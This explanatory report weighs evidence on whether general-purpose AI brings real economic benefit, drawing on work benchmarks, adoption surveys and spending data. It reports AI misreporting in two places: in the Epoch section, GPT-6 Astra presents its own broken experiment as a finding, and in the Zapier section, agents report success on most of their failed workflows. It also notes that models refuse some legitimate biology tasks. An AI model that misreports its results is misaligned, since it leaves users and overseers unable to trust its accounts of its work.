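# Whether general-purpose AI delivers real benefits, and how to judge claims about its value

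## What "real benefit" means and the steps from AI ability to value

General-purpose AI means an AI system that can be used for many kinds of task, rather than one built for a single job. Familiar examples are chatbots, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, and coding agents, which write, run and correct software with little supervision. Each is built on a large language model, a program that developers train on enormous quantities of text to predict what comes next, and then train further to follow instructions. The same model can draft a contract, translate a letter or find a software bug. People disagree sharply about what this is worth. Some think most of the promised benefits do not exist in practice, while others expect an economic change on the scale of the industrial revolution.

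People disagree about AI's benefits partly because the word "AI" covers much besides chatbots. The linguist Emily Bender lists programs that predict the shape of proteins, play chess, transcribe speech, recommend products and match photographs of faces. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argues that putting all of these under one name is a marketing device, because it suggests a single flexible thing that does them all. If a protein program speeds up drug research, that is a reason to value the protein program, but it doesn't help a law firm decide whether to pay for a chatbot. Likewise, a face-matching system that picks out the wrong suspect is no evidence against chatbots. Bender grants that some specialised systems share components with language models, so progress in one field may carry over to another, but anyone who claims this has to show the connection. She also calls the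 systems on her list purpose-built, a description that fits language models badly, since one model now does translation, programming and question-answering that once needed separate programs.

### Three versions of the charge

Calling AI "vapour" can mean that the systems cannot do what their sellers claim (the capability charge), that they can but nothing useful follows in practice (the usefulness charge), or that something useful follows but is worth less than it costs or arrives later than promised (the cost-and-timing charge). Critics often fail to separate these charges. The economist Servaas Storm, in a working paper for the Institute for New Economic Thinking, writes that language models "cannot reason" and, in the same list, that around 80% of 6,000 surveyed firms report no measurable effect on jobs or productivity. Either or both of these statements could be true, and each needs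 different evidence.

The objection that AI lacks capability has held up worst. The economists Moll and Imas (2026) doubt the grandest forecasts, but in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* they hold that an explosion in capabilities is already happening. Their example is OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A narrower version of the objection still holds, because announcements often overstate what a product did. In May 2026 Google announced that a team of its agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916.92. Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) noted in *AI as Normal Technology* that the prompt was many thousands of lines long, and that Google had not said how many retries the agents needed or checked whether they had copied student operating systems available online. Kapoor and his colleagues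 still counted the run as further evidence that agents can work for very long periods without getting stuck.

AI's ability to do a task does not show that using it brings a benefit. *Thousands of CEOs admit AI had no impact on employment or productivity* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes a survey of 6,000 executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia, apparently the one Storm cites. Nearly 90% of firms reported that AI had no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. This result is a problem for companies selling AI, but it does not show that AI is useless everywhere. The Next Web (2026) reports that the bank Goldman Sachs found no meaningful relationship between AI adoption and productivity across the economy, but did find a median gain of around 30% in two specific uses. A firm with a gain like that can show that AI is useful to it, but may still not know whether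 the gain covers the cost of subscriptions, training and staff time spent correcting mistakes.

So the objection about cost and timing can hold even if the other two fail. The technology writer Molly White found AI tools more broadly useful than blockchains but saw "similarly monstrous costs". Willison (2024) highlighted her central doubt, that nobody can build a hundred-billion-dollar industry on something "kind of useful, mostly in mundane ways". Moll and Imas focus on timing. They accept the abilities in full but still think growth above 10% a year is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. Higher scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks used to evaluate AI systems, would not change their view, because they had already assumed high scores.

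### The steps from ability to value

An AI system's ability becomes value by way of several steps, and the gain can leak away at any of them.

1. Completing a task. A system can pass a test and still fail unpredictably at work.
2. Being used. People may lack access, permission or trust, or may try a tool and drop it.
3. Speeding up a worker. Checking and correcting the output can eat the time that drafting saved.
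4. Raising a firm's output. The faster task may not have been the one holding the firm back.
5. Raising national productivity. Gains in a few firms or occupations may be too small a share of the economy to matter, or may come at the expense of competitors.
6. Improving lives. The extra income may go to a few people, or the work may get worse.

Some of these failures are easy to underrate. Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan gave an example for the first step in a July 2026 keynote, published in his newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, as *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026). An agent with 70% accuracy might always succeed on 70% of tasks and always fail on the rest, so a firm could hand over the tasks it does well. But if it fails any given task three times in ten, without warning, the firm can hand over very little. None of the agent benchmarks his team examined distinguished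 between these two kinds of agent.

For the fourth step, he estimates that coding and debugging make up perhaps a third of a software engineer's work. The rest is deciding what to build and taking responsibility for what ships. If he is right, an agent that coded and debugged instantly would make the whole job only one and a half times as fast.

On the last step, Willison (2026) cites early findings by Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye, who followed 200 employees at an American technology company from April to December 2025. They found that AI intensified work rather than reducing it, as employees ran several tasks at once and revived jobs they had long put off, which a manager might record as a success.

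Value can also reach people without passing through a firm. Rogelberg cites a Stanford-led study of browsing data from 200,000 US households, in which generative AI made online chores such as travel planning and job hunting between 76% and 176% more efficient. People spent the time they saved with friends or watching television. This raised no company's output, but many of them presumably enjoyed their evenings more. Economists count that gain as consumer surplus (what a product is worth to its users beyond what they pay for it). Bender (2026) objects even to this kind of benefit, arguing in a September post that the promise of "freeing up time" devalues the tasks people hand to software and is roughly the opposite of being present in what one is doing.

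Each step needs its own measurement. Narayanan, in World Bank slides titled *AI as Normal Technology*, pairs model abilities with benchmarks, products with uplift studies, adoption with surveys, and wider effects with economic indicators. Uplift studies measure how access to AI changes a person's speed or output. Evidence from one step is at best a hint about the next. Most exaggerated claims about AI, favourable and hostile, skip several steps.

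### The economic terms

The benefit of an AI system is the difference between what happens with it and what would have happened without it, which is called the counterfactual. A programmer who finishes a job in four hours with an AI agent has gained nothing if she would have finished in four hours with a search engine and a helpful colleague. If she would never have attempted the job without the agent, her gain is the value of the finished job minus the value of what she would otherwise have done with the time.

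Net value is benefits minus all costs, including checking, correction and harm to others. Suppose a chatbot saves a lawyer 60 minutes of drafting, she spends 35 minutes checking the draft, and her share of the subscription costs as much as 5 minutes of her time. The net saving is 20 minutes, a third of the gross saving, and one missed error that reaches a court could wipe out months of such savings. Social Europe's *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution* (2026) bases its whole forecast on the need for checking, which it expects to keep growth disappointing however strong the technology is.

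Labour productivity is output per hour worked. Total factor productivity is output relative to all inputs together, including capital such as machines and buildings as well as labour. Economists usually estimate its growth as what is left over:

growth in total factor productivity = growth in output − (capital's share of income × growth in capital) − (labour's share × growth in hours)

In an invented example, output grows by 4%, hours worked by 1% and capital by 6%, and capital earns a third of all income. Labour productivity then grows by about 3%, and total factor productivity by 4 − 2 − 0.67, or about 1.3%. More than half of the improvement per hour came from giving each worker more equipment, which had to be paid for. This matters for AI because a country can raise output per hour by building many data centres, but that increase does not by itself show that the country is producing more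 from the same inputs.

A general-purpose technology spreads widely, keeps improving and prompts further inventions, as electricity did. The similar term "general-purpose AI" describes what one program can do, whereas calling AI a general-purpose technology is a much larger claim about history and the economy. In the Federal Reserve staff paper *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) judge that AI appears to have all three traits, though its effect on aggregate productivity has been small so far.

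Private value is the benefit to the person or firm using the system, while social value includes the effects on everyone. The two can differ within a single office. Platformer discusses "workslop", AI-generated work that looks finished but does little to advance the task. The sender saves an hour, but a colleague then spends an hour fixing the work. Private and social value can also differ in dealings between firms and citizens. Narayanan observes that AI has made it much easier to file a lawsuit, which helps the person suing but makes more work for lawyers, and whether society gains depends on which lawsuits people file.

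Present value here means benefit that already exists, not the accounting sense of what future payments are worth today. Expected value is benefit that may come, with each possible outcome weighted by its probability. The executives in Rogelberg's survey, most of whose firms had seen no effect so far, forecast a 1.4% rise in productivity over the next three years. The scenarios that Anthropic published in September 2026 are also predictions. *Anthropic says AI can boost U.S. GDP by 32%* (Ferreira, 2026) took its headline from the extreme end of those scenarios, where US output reaches as much as $44.4 trillion within four years. Moll and Imas note that only the "extreme" scenario reaches double-digit growth. Expected gains tend to be built into budgets before they arrive. CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* reports that in February 2026 the Congressional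 Budget Office, which prepares the US government's official budget forecasts, added an assumed AI productivity gain to its baseline for the first time.

Weak results today do not rule out larger benefits later. Economists at the San Francisco Fed, quoted in Fortune (2026), compare the current figures with those of the mid-1990s, just before computers produced a measurable boom. But the figures would also be flat if no boom were coming, so the comparison shows little more than that a delay is possible.

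### The main positions

Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna are the best-known critics who call AI a con. The cover text of their book, *The AI Con* (2025), describes products already in use in healthcare, education, government and policing as "unreliable, ineffective, unjust and dangerous". Their case is stronger for covering both whether the products work and whom they hurt, since a perfectly reliable tool can still be unjust. Bender also writes that researchers have presented the size of a dataset, or the variety of subtasks in a test, as a stand-in for general ability, and have then made unsupported claims of general "understanding". This is a fair complaint about claims of human-like intelligence, but it has less force against claims of value, because a buyer who needs invoices sorted does not care whether the system understands them. Bender and Hanna have not softened their criticism,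 and in *Don't Drink the BAAJA Blast*, a November 2026 episode of their podcast Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, they greeted US election results as a rejection of AI boosters and data centres.

Narayanan and his co-author Sayash Kapoor hold that AI is "normal technology". *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) counts electricity and the internet as normal too, and offers the thesis as a description of AI today, a prediction about the foreseeable future and a prescription for how to treat it. Readers often take the phrase as a dismissal, but in the 2026 keynote Narayanan called AI transformative on the scale of the industrial revolution and added, "We're not AI skeptics."

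They doubt the speed. Factory owners first replaced steam engines with electric power and changed nothing else, and the gains did not come. It took about 40 years to work out that electricity let them rearrange the whole factory around the assembly line, with new training, hiring and labour law to match. Narayanan expects AI to need decades of similar reorganisation, which he says has barely begun even in software. He also reports that over roughly two years of model releases from three leading companies, measured accuracy rose sharply while reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. For now, he argues, an agent can have at most two of three properties: general-purpose, automated, and trusted where the stakes are high.

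Narayanan's emphasis has changed since he co-wrote *AI Snake Oil*, a book whose title suggests skepticism about AI. He now says that AI's economic potential is "already there", but that realizing it depends on work outside the laboratory. The one exception he makes is that a break with past patterns, for instance through AI systems that improve themselves, could overturn his forecast.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expects something close to that break. In a January 2026 essay quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he wrote that if progress continues at its current pace, "which is not certain", AI will be better than humans at essentially everything within a few years. Ojha, in *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*, reports that the same essay treats sustained growth of 10–20% a year as plausible. After fifteen years, an economy growing at 10% is about four times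 as large, and one growing at 20% is about fifteen times as large. Moll and Imas, who recommend thinking about growth this way, point out that even doubling in fifteen years takes 4.7% a year, more than twice the current rate.

Amodei's later essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, gives the mechanism: AI that does most cognitive tasks far better than people would speed up science, technology and business operations, and would help build still better AI. He expects severe job losses and inequality along with the growth, so he does not promise that everyone will benefit. He sells AI and has an interest in its looking powerful, which is a reason to test his forecast but does not make it wrong. Anthropic used to support rules requiring developers to disclose their safety practices, but he now wants mandatory testing and government power to block dangerous models.

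Amodei and Narayanan are closer than their labels suggest, since both think today's systems are powerful and both see obstacles outside the laboratory. Narayanan notes that clinical trials for a new treatment often take 10 to 15 years, whatever a computer can do. Amodei says a drug takes 7 to 8 years to get through the regulatory pipeline and warns that, without reform, AI will overload the system. He thinks better drugs, simulation and changed rules can shorten the wait, while Narayanan thinks similar obstacles across the whole economy will take decades to overcome.

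## Tests of whether AI can complete paid work

To check whether today's AI systems are as powerful as Amodei and Narayanan both believe, the most direct method is to give one a job that a client once paid a person to do and ask whether the client would have accepted the result. Several groups now run such tests. The best scores they published in the second half of 2026 range from about 16% to about 76%, and much of that spread comes from differences in test design.

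The builder of a work benchmark must choose the tasks, someone to produce a human version, a grader and a pass mark. Tasks may come from a real market, from the builder's own office or from experts who write them for the benchmark. The human version may be a professional's best work or an average day's. The grader may be an expert in the field, a trained evaluator or another AI model. The pass mark can depend on whether the AI's work is as good as the human's, whether a client would accept it, or how many items it satisfies on a rubric (a checklist of what good work should contain). The same piece of work can pass by one of these standards and fail by another.

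### The Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index tests whether AI can complete whole freelance projects. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research group, built it with Scale AI, a company that supplies training and test data to AI developers. As Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) explain in *Remote Labor Index*, the team recruited 358 freelancers by advertising on the platform Upwork and bought samples of their past work for an average of $41 each. The freelancers had completed 89 earlier jobs on average, so the AI has to match an established professional. The team collected 550 projects from them, added a few dozen from other sources, and kept 240 after several rounds of checking.

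Each project consists of a client's brief, the files the freelancer started from and the finished work. The jobs include product models, architectural drawings, animated advertisements, data analysis and video games. Half of them took the freelancer more than 11.5 hours, and a few took over 100. The median price was $200. An AI agent gets the brief and the files and has to complete the job by itself.

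Three evaluators compare the AI's work with the freelancer's and decide by majority whether it passes. To pass, it must satisfy the brief at least as well as the freelancer's work and be something a reasonable client would accept. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed rubrics, but found that a design could satisfy the rubric and still fall short of professional standards.

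When the index appeared in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%, or about six projects. Those projects were worth $1,720 out of a possible $143,991, or 1.2%, so the projects Manus completed successfully were worth less than average. Evaluators found poor quality in 46% of AI submissions, missing parts in 36% and corrupt or unusable files in 18%. Some agents delivered 8 seconds of video when the client wanted 8 minutes, or drew a house that looked different from one view to the next. The few successes were mostly in sound editing, image generation, report writing and interactive charts.

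The rate has since risen about sixfold. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives 15.8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Scale AI's leaderboard page, *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, also lists 15.8% for Fable 5. Press reports in July 2026 gave 16.1% because they used the first version of the Center's results, which was incomplete. According to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, in *AI打工大排行* (2026), US export controls had interrupted the evaluation after 218 of the 240 projects. The 15.8% result is older than GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.2, so the best current systems may well do better.

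A rate of 15.8% is about 38 of the 240 projects. If those projects were a random sample of such work, the true rate could be anywhere from roughly 11% to 20%. That range is wide, but chance cannot explain a rise from six projects to 38.

Better models explain only part of the higher rate, because the test conditions also changed. In the original tests, Scale AI capped spending at $30 a project. The cap was $50 for the July results, except for Fable 5, which had a cap of $150 because its tokens (the units of text that developers charge for) cost more. Agents also had up to 24 hours, a desktop with more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent that criticised each draft until it approved the work or the budget ran out. The Center for AI Safety found that this critic improved results, but it has not yet studied the effect of spending in detail. The higher rate is still real for practical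 purposes, because a client could pay for the same set-up.

The index covers only 23 of Upwork's 64 categories of work, but The Decoder's headline, *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, applied the rate to freelancing as a whole. The index leaves out tutoring, project management and anything else that needs conversation with a client or a team, which probably makes AI look better than it would across the whole market. But it also leaves out back-end programming, because evaluators cannot easily inspect it in a web browser, and programming is one of the things AI does best.

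### When AI grades the work

Human grading is slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety built an AI judge to replace it. The judge opened both versions of a project in real software and decided whether a client would accept the AI's work. The team tuned it on four older models until its overall pass rate matched the human one, at about 3%. On two newer models, however, the judge passed projects more than twice as often as human evaluators did: 17.9% versus 6.3% for GPT-5.5, and 18.8% versus 8.3% for Opus 4.8.

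One of GPT-5.5's submissions shows how this can happen. The client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture made with an image generator, but the 3D model it was supposed to show was bare and misshapen. A grader has to open the 3D file to notice, and AI systems are still weak at operating that kind of software. The AI judge ranked the AI models in nearly the right order, so it is useful for tracking progress, but its pass rates are a poor guide to how much work a client would accept. The same doubt applies to any test whose AI grader has not been checked against people on recent models.

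Human evaluators have limits too. Mazeika and colleagues report that theirs agreed 94.4% of the time, but almost every submission at the time was a clear failure, and evaluators who rejected everything without looking would have agreed 100% of the time. Agreement is harder to reach on work that is nearly good enough, and Mazeika and colleagues expect it to fall as AI work becomes more complex.

### Why 65% of a rubric can mean no finished tasks

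Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has run a similar test on its own staff's work. In *How close is AI to taking my job*, the researcher Anson Ho gave the best agents of the time three tasks that Epoch staff had done, mostly his own. The agents failed all three. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) turned the idea into the Epoch Automation Reports in *We tried to automate Epoch*. The reports cover five kinds of regular work, including graphic design and planning research projects. Epoch grades the results on a rubric, to the standard it expects of an employee.

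In October 2026 Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra shared the top score, satisfying 65% of rubric items on average. Only a score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over. A month later Epoch tested six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two highest on its general index of AI capability. None met the employee standard, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

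A model can satisfy two-thirds of the requirements and still finish none of the jobs. If a task has ten requirements that must all be met, and a model meets each one 65% of the time, independently of the others, it will complete the task only about 1.3% of the time (0.65^10). Real requirements are not independent, since one bad decision early on can spoil several of them at once, but the gap between partial and complete success remains. A modest rise in a model's rubric score can also greatly increase the share of tasks it finishes. At 90% per requirement, the model would finish 35% of such tasks, and at 99% it would finish 90%.

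An average also gives every item on the rubric similar weight, and Hong and colleagues suspect that the models earned their points on the easy ones. For example, GPT-6 Astra could suggest promising research directions, but when it ran a pilot experiment, it limited answer length so tightly that 22% of runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models it was studying. An experiment with this flaw might still meet most of the rubric's requirements, but a manager would send it back.

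Epoch dropped one task, a basic chart-making job, because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first attempt. Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work, which is good evidence of value because the people who set the standard also changed how they work. But if Epoch removes tasks once AI can do them, only tasks that AI fails will remain, and the headline result that no model met the standard will stay true however much work Epoch has handed over. Anyone following these scores should also count the dropped tasks.

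### Why other tests give such different numbers

The tasks in OpenAI's GDPval, released in September 2025, are much smaller than a whole freelance project. They cover 44 occupations, and in each one a model produces a single piece of work, such as a report, which experts compare with a professional's. Mazeika and colleagues describe the results as near human parity on tasks that many professions share, such as writing and web search. At the time, the best agent on their own index passed 2.5% of projects. The two results are compatible because writing one good document from clear instructions is easier than delivering a consistent set of drawings, models and pictures. Mazeika and colleagues take GDPval as a sign that AI could help people at work, and their own index as a test of whether it could replace that work entirely.

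Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) write in *GDPx*, an article from the research firm SemiAnalysis, that GDPval is still the general-purpose benchmark developers report most often when they release a model. They call it "woefully inadequate" for today's systems because OpenAI designed it before agents were in common use. In one popular adaptation, the testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) scores models on GDPval tasks with Elo ratings, a system from chess in which a rating depends on wins and losses against other players. GPT-6 Astra scored about 45 points below its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, which on the usual Elo scale means graders would prefer the older model's work about 56% of the time. This adaptation has no pass mark, so a buyer can't tell from the ratings whether either model's work is good enough to use.

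APEX-Agents comes from Mercor, a company that hires experts to write material for AI developers. The benchmark has agents carry out multi-hour tasks in investment banking, corporate law and management consulting, using ordinary office software. Another benchmark, Agents' Last Exam, tries to cover many occupations. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) criticise both Agents' Last Exam and GDPval for choosing fields by their share of the economy or from the US government's list of occupations. They expect AI's benefits to be concentrated in a few fields that can pay for the strongest models. The 206 tasks in their own benchmark, GDPx, therefore cover areas such as chip design, biology, finance and law, but not government or real estate.

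| Test | Published by | Work tested | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | Center for AI Safety | Past freelance projects | 15.8% of projects (Fable 5, July 2026) |
| Epoch Automation Reports | Hong and colleagues | Epoch's own office tasks | 65% of rubric items (Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, October 2026) |
| APEX-Agents | Mercor | Banking, law and consulting tasks | 75.5% (Claude Sonnet 5.5, September 2026) |
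| GDPx | Kan and colleagues | Difficult tasks in 11 fields | 19.3% (GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026) |

The gap is widest in law and finance. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* page lists Claude Opus 5.5 at 73.5% on APEX-Agents, whose tasks come largely from those fields. Opus 5.5 was also the top model on GDPx when that benchmark appeared in early November, with 12%, but almost every model scored exactly zero on its finance and legal tasks. GDPx's creators wanted tasks that the best models would usually fail, and they gave no credit for partly correct answers in law and finance. This makes GDPx good at separating strong models, but it also means that a zero doesn't measure the share of legal work AI can do, and neither does the 73.5% on APEX-Agents.

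Refusals also lower some scores. Safety filters stop several models from attempting GDPx tasks in biology and cybersecurity, and Kan and colleagues count those tasks as failures on their main leaderboard. This can understate what a model could do, but it reflects the model's practical value, since a biologist gets no help when a model refuses the request.

Even tasks of the same type can produce very different scores. Mercor added 100 new tasks to a public benchmark of difficult web searches. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol scored 89.4% on the original and 63.2% on the extended version. Developers may have trained their models on the public questions, or Mercor may have written harder ones. Mercor has a financial interest in this result because it makes money from new expert-written tasks, but a buyer should still expect a model to do worse on private work than on a well-known test.

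### Do high scores prove value?

OpenAI promises "unmatched speed, accuracy, and judgment" on the most demanding professional work on the launch page for its new model, *GPT-6 Astra*. That could be true even if the work is unusable, because being better than rival models doesn't mean meeting a client's requirements. GPT-6 Astra shared first place in Epoch's October test, but by Epoch's standard, someone would have had to reject or revise everything it produced.

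The unpredictable failures that Narayanan warned about are harder to manage when the agent doesn't report them. The software company Zapier tests agents on business workflows that run across several applications, and passes an agent only if every part of the final result is right. Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard* page cites an analysis of failed attempts, which found that a Claude Opus model had reported success in 72% of its failures, GPT-5.4 in 84% and a Gemini model in 91%. Artificial Analysis later measured a 69% success rate for GPT-6 Astra on its own version of the test. If newer agents still report their failures as successes, a firm would have to check every result to find the 31% that are wrong.

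High scores are some evidence of value. Models have steadily improved on these tests, and Epoch's chart task shows that people hand a specific job over to a model once it becomes good enough. A buyer can reasonably infer value from a score if the tasks closely resemble their own, they would use the same pass mark, and the grader was reliable. Few published scores meet all three conditions for any particular firm.

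### Does failure on whole projects prove there is no value?

AI that fails 84% of freelance projects can still be useful to the people who commission them, because people don't throw away every draft that needs work. The Remote Labor Index counts no savings from a failed attempt, because its measure of cost savings treats the attempt as infinitely expensive. That makes sense for measuring full automation, but it can make AI seem nearly worthless to those clients.

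Suppose a job costs H to do from scratch. An AI attempt costs A, checking it costs C, the chance that it passes is p, and repairing a failed draft costs R. Using AI saves money on average if:

A + C + (1 − p) × R < H

If failed drafts are useless, repair means starting again, so R equals H and the condition becomes A + C < p × H. For the median project on the index, at $200, and Fable 5's average pass rate of 15.8%, the attempt and the check would together have to cost less than about $32. The Center allowed Fable 5 to spend up to $150 on a project, so a client who discarded every failed draft could easily lose money, even with the best agent in the table.

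If repairing a failed draft costs $100, half the price of the job, the attempt and the check can together cost up to about $116 before using the agent loses money. Even an agent that never passed would save money if the attempt, the check and the repair together cost less than $200. The automation rate therefore doesn't determine whether an agent saves money, since a large saving is possible at a rate of zero and a loss is possible at a respectable rate.

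Clients who know which kinds of work AI does well can also get a pass rate well above the average by giving it only those jobs. The Center for AI Safety found that AI's work was no less likely to pass when a project had taken people longer. Current models can finish in minutes some digital art and programming that would take a person hours, but they fail at transcribing music, which a skilled professional can do quickly.

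Benchmarks give some idea of how long it takes to check AI work. Evaluators on the index took 11.4 minutes on average to judge a project, against a median of 11.5 hours to produce one, which suggests that spotting a bad draft is usually quick. However, they had a freelancer's finished version to compare it with, which a client would not. Repair time is harder to estimate, and measuring it takes experiments that time people working with and without AI. It depends heavily on what went wrong. A designer could probably thin out a cluttered chart in a few minutes. A researcher fixing GPT-6 Astra's pilot experiment would have to notice that 22% of the runs had returned nothing, work out why, run them again and rewrite the conclusions, which amounts to much of the original job.

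## What use, spending and revenue show about value

People who use AI at work soon learn how long a faulty draft takes to repair, which a benchmark cannot show. If they keep using it or paying for it, they presumably think it is worth the trouble. Counts of users, spending and revenue are therefore evidence of value that doesn't depend on anyone's choice of test tasks. Counts of users are the hardest to interpret. Published figures for the United States at the end of 2025 ranged from 18% to 78%.

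### Why adoption rates differ

Both figures appear in a Federal Reserve note by Allen (2026), *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, which compares three surveys. The 18% is the share of firms that told the Census Bureau they used AI. The 78% is the share of the workforce employed at firms whose executives told the Atlanta Fed that the firm used AI. In the third survey, 41% of workers said they used generative AI in their own jobs. All three figures can be true, since someone can work for a firm that uses AI without using it themselves.

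Firm size explains part of the gap. Firms with fewer than 50 employees make up 95% of American firms but employ 27% of workers, while firms with 250 or more make up under 1% and employ 56%. Large firms use AI more, so the rate is higher when each firm counts in proportion to its staff. The Census Bureau working paper *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* puts the rate for the winter of 2025–26 at 18% of firms, or 32% when weighted by employment.

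The Census figure is still far below the Atlanta Fed's, which is also weighted by employment. Some of the gap probably comes from the questions, because the Atlanta Fed gave executives a list of seven technologies, including robotics and autonomous vehicles. But even for large language models alone, its figure was 54%. Allen suggests that firms answering the Census Bureau may report only substantial use, and that senior executives may feel pressure to report AI use as a sign of efficiency.

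The Census Bureau has also changed its question twice, as Willison (2026) describes in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*. Until November 2025 the Bureau asked whether a business had used AI "in producing goods or services" in the last two weeks. It then asked about "any of its business functions", which includes marketing, accounts and hiring. Allen found that reported adoption in manufacturing more than doubled from the old series to the new one, but because the question had changed, the jump is weak evidence about what factories were doing. In October 2026 the Bureau replaced "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" because of an executive order that, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), replaced the term. This second change seems to have had little effect on the results. According to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a consultant's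 copy of the Census data, the rate was 24.6% in the last survey with the old name and 24.2% and 25.0% in the next two.

Whether a survey asks workers or firms can change which region appears to use AI more. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms*, note that Americans use AI more than Europeans in surveys of workers but less in surveys of firms.

Ramp, which provides corporate cards and pays bills for businesses, measures AI adoption from payments rather than surveys. It counts a customer as an adopter if the customer paid for an AI product or service that month. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) puts the share of adopters at 56.8% for October. Epoch AI's polling tracks use on most days, a stricter standard, and *The Epoch Brief* (Stewart, 2026) reports that such use has more than doubled.

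| Measure | Question or test | Latest result | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau business survey | Whether the firm used "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)" in the last two weeks, in "any of its business functions" | 25.0% of firms (two weeks to 1 November 2026) | Kent Applied |
| Bick, Blandin and Deming's worker survey | "Do you use Generative AI for your job?", with follow-up questions on how often | 39.2% of employed adults in the past week (second quarter of 2026) | St. Louis Fed |
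| Epoch AI's polling | Near-daily use of AI | More than doubled (reported October 2026) | Stewart |
| Ramp AI Index | No question: any payment for AI during the month | 56.8% of Ramp's business customers (October 2026) | Kharazian |

Ramp's figure is easy to misread because the index covers Ramp's own customers, who are not a random sample of American firms. In October 2026 the St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) cited the index as showing that more than half of all businesses paid for AI, in the same weeks that the Census Bureau found fewer than a quarter using it at all. As the St. Louis Fed points out, the index also misses the use of free tools and of AI features built into other software.

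People who have adopted AI may also use it very little. In November 2025, 41% of workers used generative AI for their jobs, but only 12% had used it every day of the previous week. The share of working hours in which people use AI is a more useful figure. The St. Louis Fed's *Does generative AI save time at work?*, which draws on the same worker survey, puts it at 6.3% of all working hours in the second quarter of 2026, up from 4.1% in 2024. That averages about two and a half hours per worker in a 40-hour week.

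### What a purchase reveals

Economists often infer how much people value something from their choices, an approach called revealed preference. Applied to AI, this approach treats people's use of it and spending on it as evidence that they find it valuable.

1. A buyer could have kept the money, and spent it on an AI tool instead.
2. So the buyer expected the tool to be worth at least its price.
3. A buyer who keeps paying has tried the tool, and now has experience to go on.
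4. So the tool is probably worth at least its price to that buyer, and total spending is a rough minimum for what all buyers gain before they pay.

Spending is only a minimum estimate of value because buyers may pay far less than a tool is worth to them. A translator who pays $20 a month for a tool that saves her $500 of work adds $20 to the spending figures.

Free users pay nothing, so their use doesn't show that they value a chatbot above any price. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that most generative AI tools cost consumers little or nothing. The Next Web reported that OpenAI had 50 million paying subscribers in 2026, while The Decoder reported that the company had been aiming for a billion weekly users. People who don't pay still show that they prefer the chatbot to whatever else they might have done with the time, but that could be using a search engine or doing nothing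 much. OpenAI is also building an advertising business. Advertisers pay for users' attention, so growth in that revenue is poor evidence that users are getting more out of ChatGPT.

Prices below cost also make it harder to judge value from spending. Suppose a subscription costs $30 a month to provide and sells for $20. Its buyers have shown that it is worth $20 to them, but investors cover the other $10, so the service may be worth less than the resources it uses. OpenAI lost $13.5 billion on its operations last quarter, according to Landymore's *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (2026). This doesn't prove that it sells each answer at a loss, because AI companies also spend heavily on research and on training future models, as Carollo and colleagues explain. Costs are also falling fast. Stewart cites an estimate by David Roodman and Luke Emberson that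 a fixed level of AI performance has become about 47% cheaper every quarter for three years. At that rate, the $30 subscription would cost about $16 to provide three months later, if its users were content with the same performance.

In business, the person who pays for a tool is often not the person who uses it. A manager may buy a thousand subscriptions and then press staff to use them. *Mind the Gap* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) finds that adoption is closely linked to whether firms actively encourage workers to use AI. Encouragement might help people discover good uses, or it might lead them to open the chatbot only because their employer tracks use. Workers spending their own money is better evidence of value. Vistage, a business coaching firm, cites a study in which nearly half of American workers used AI without telling their employer, and about two-thirds of those paid for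 it themselves. The "nearly half" figure looks too high, since the worker survey found that only 41% used generative AI for their jobs, with or without permission.

Firms may also buy AI because they are afraid of falling behind. If two rival law firms each subscribe to keep up with the other, both may be right to do so, even though neither ends up ahead. Their clients may gain from cheaper or faster work, but we can't tell that from the subscriptions alone. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), which reports the executive survey behind Rogelberg's article, found that 69% of firms used AI, though most had yet to notice any effect. Buying to keep up with rivals, or in hope of later gains, would explain this pattern.

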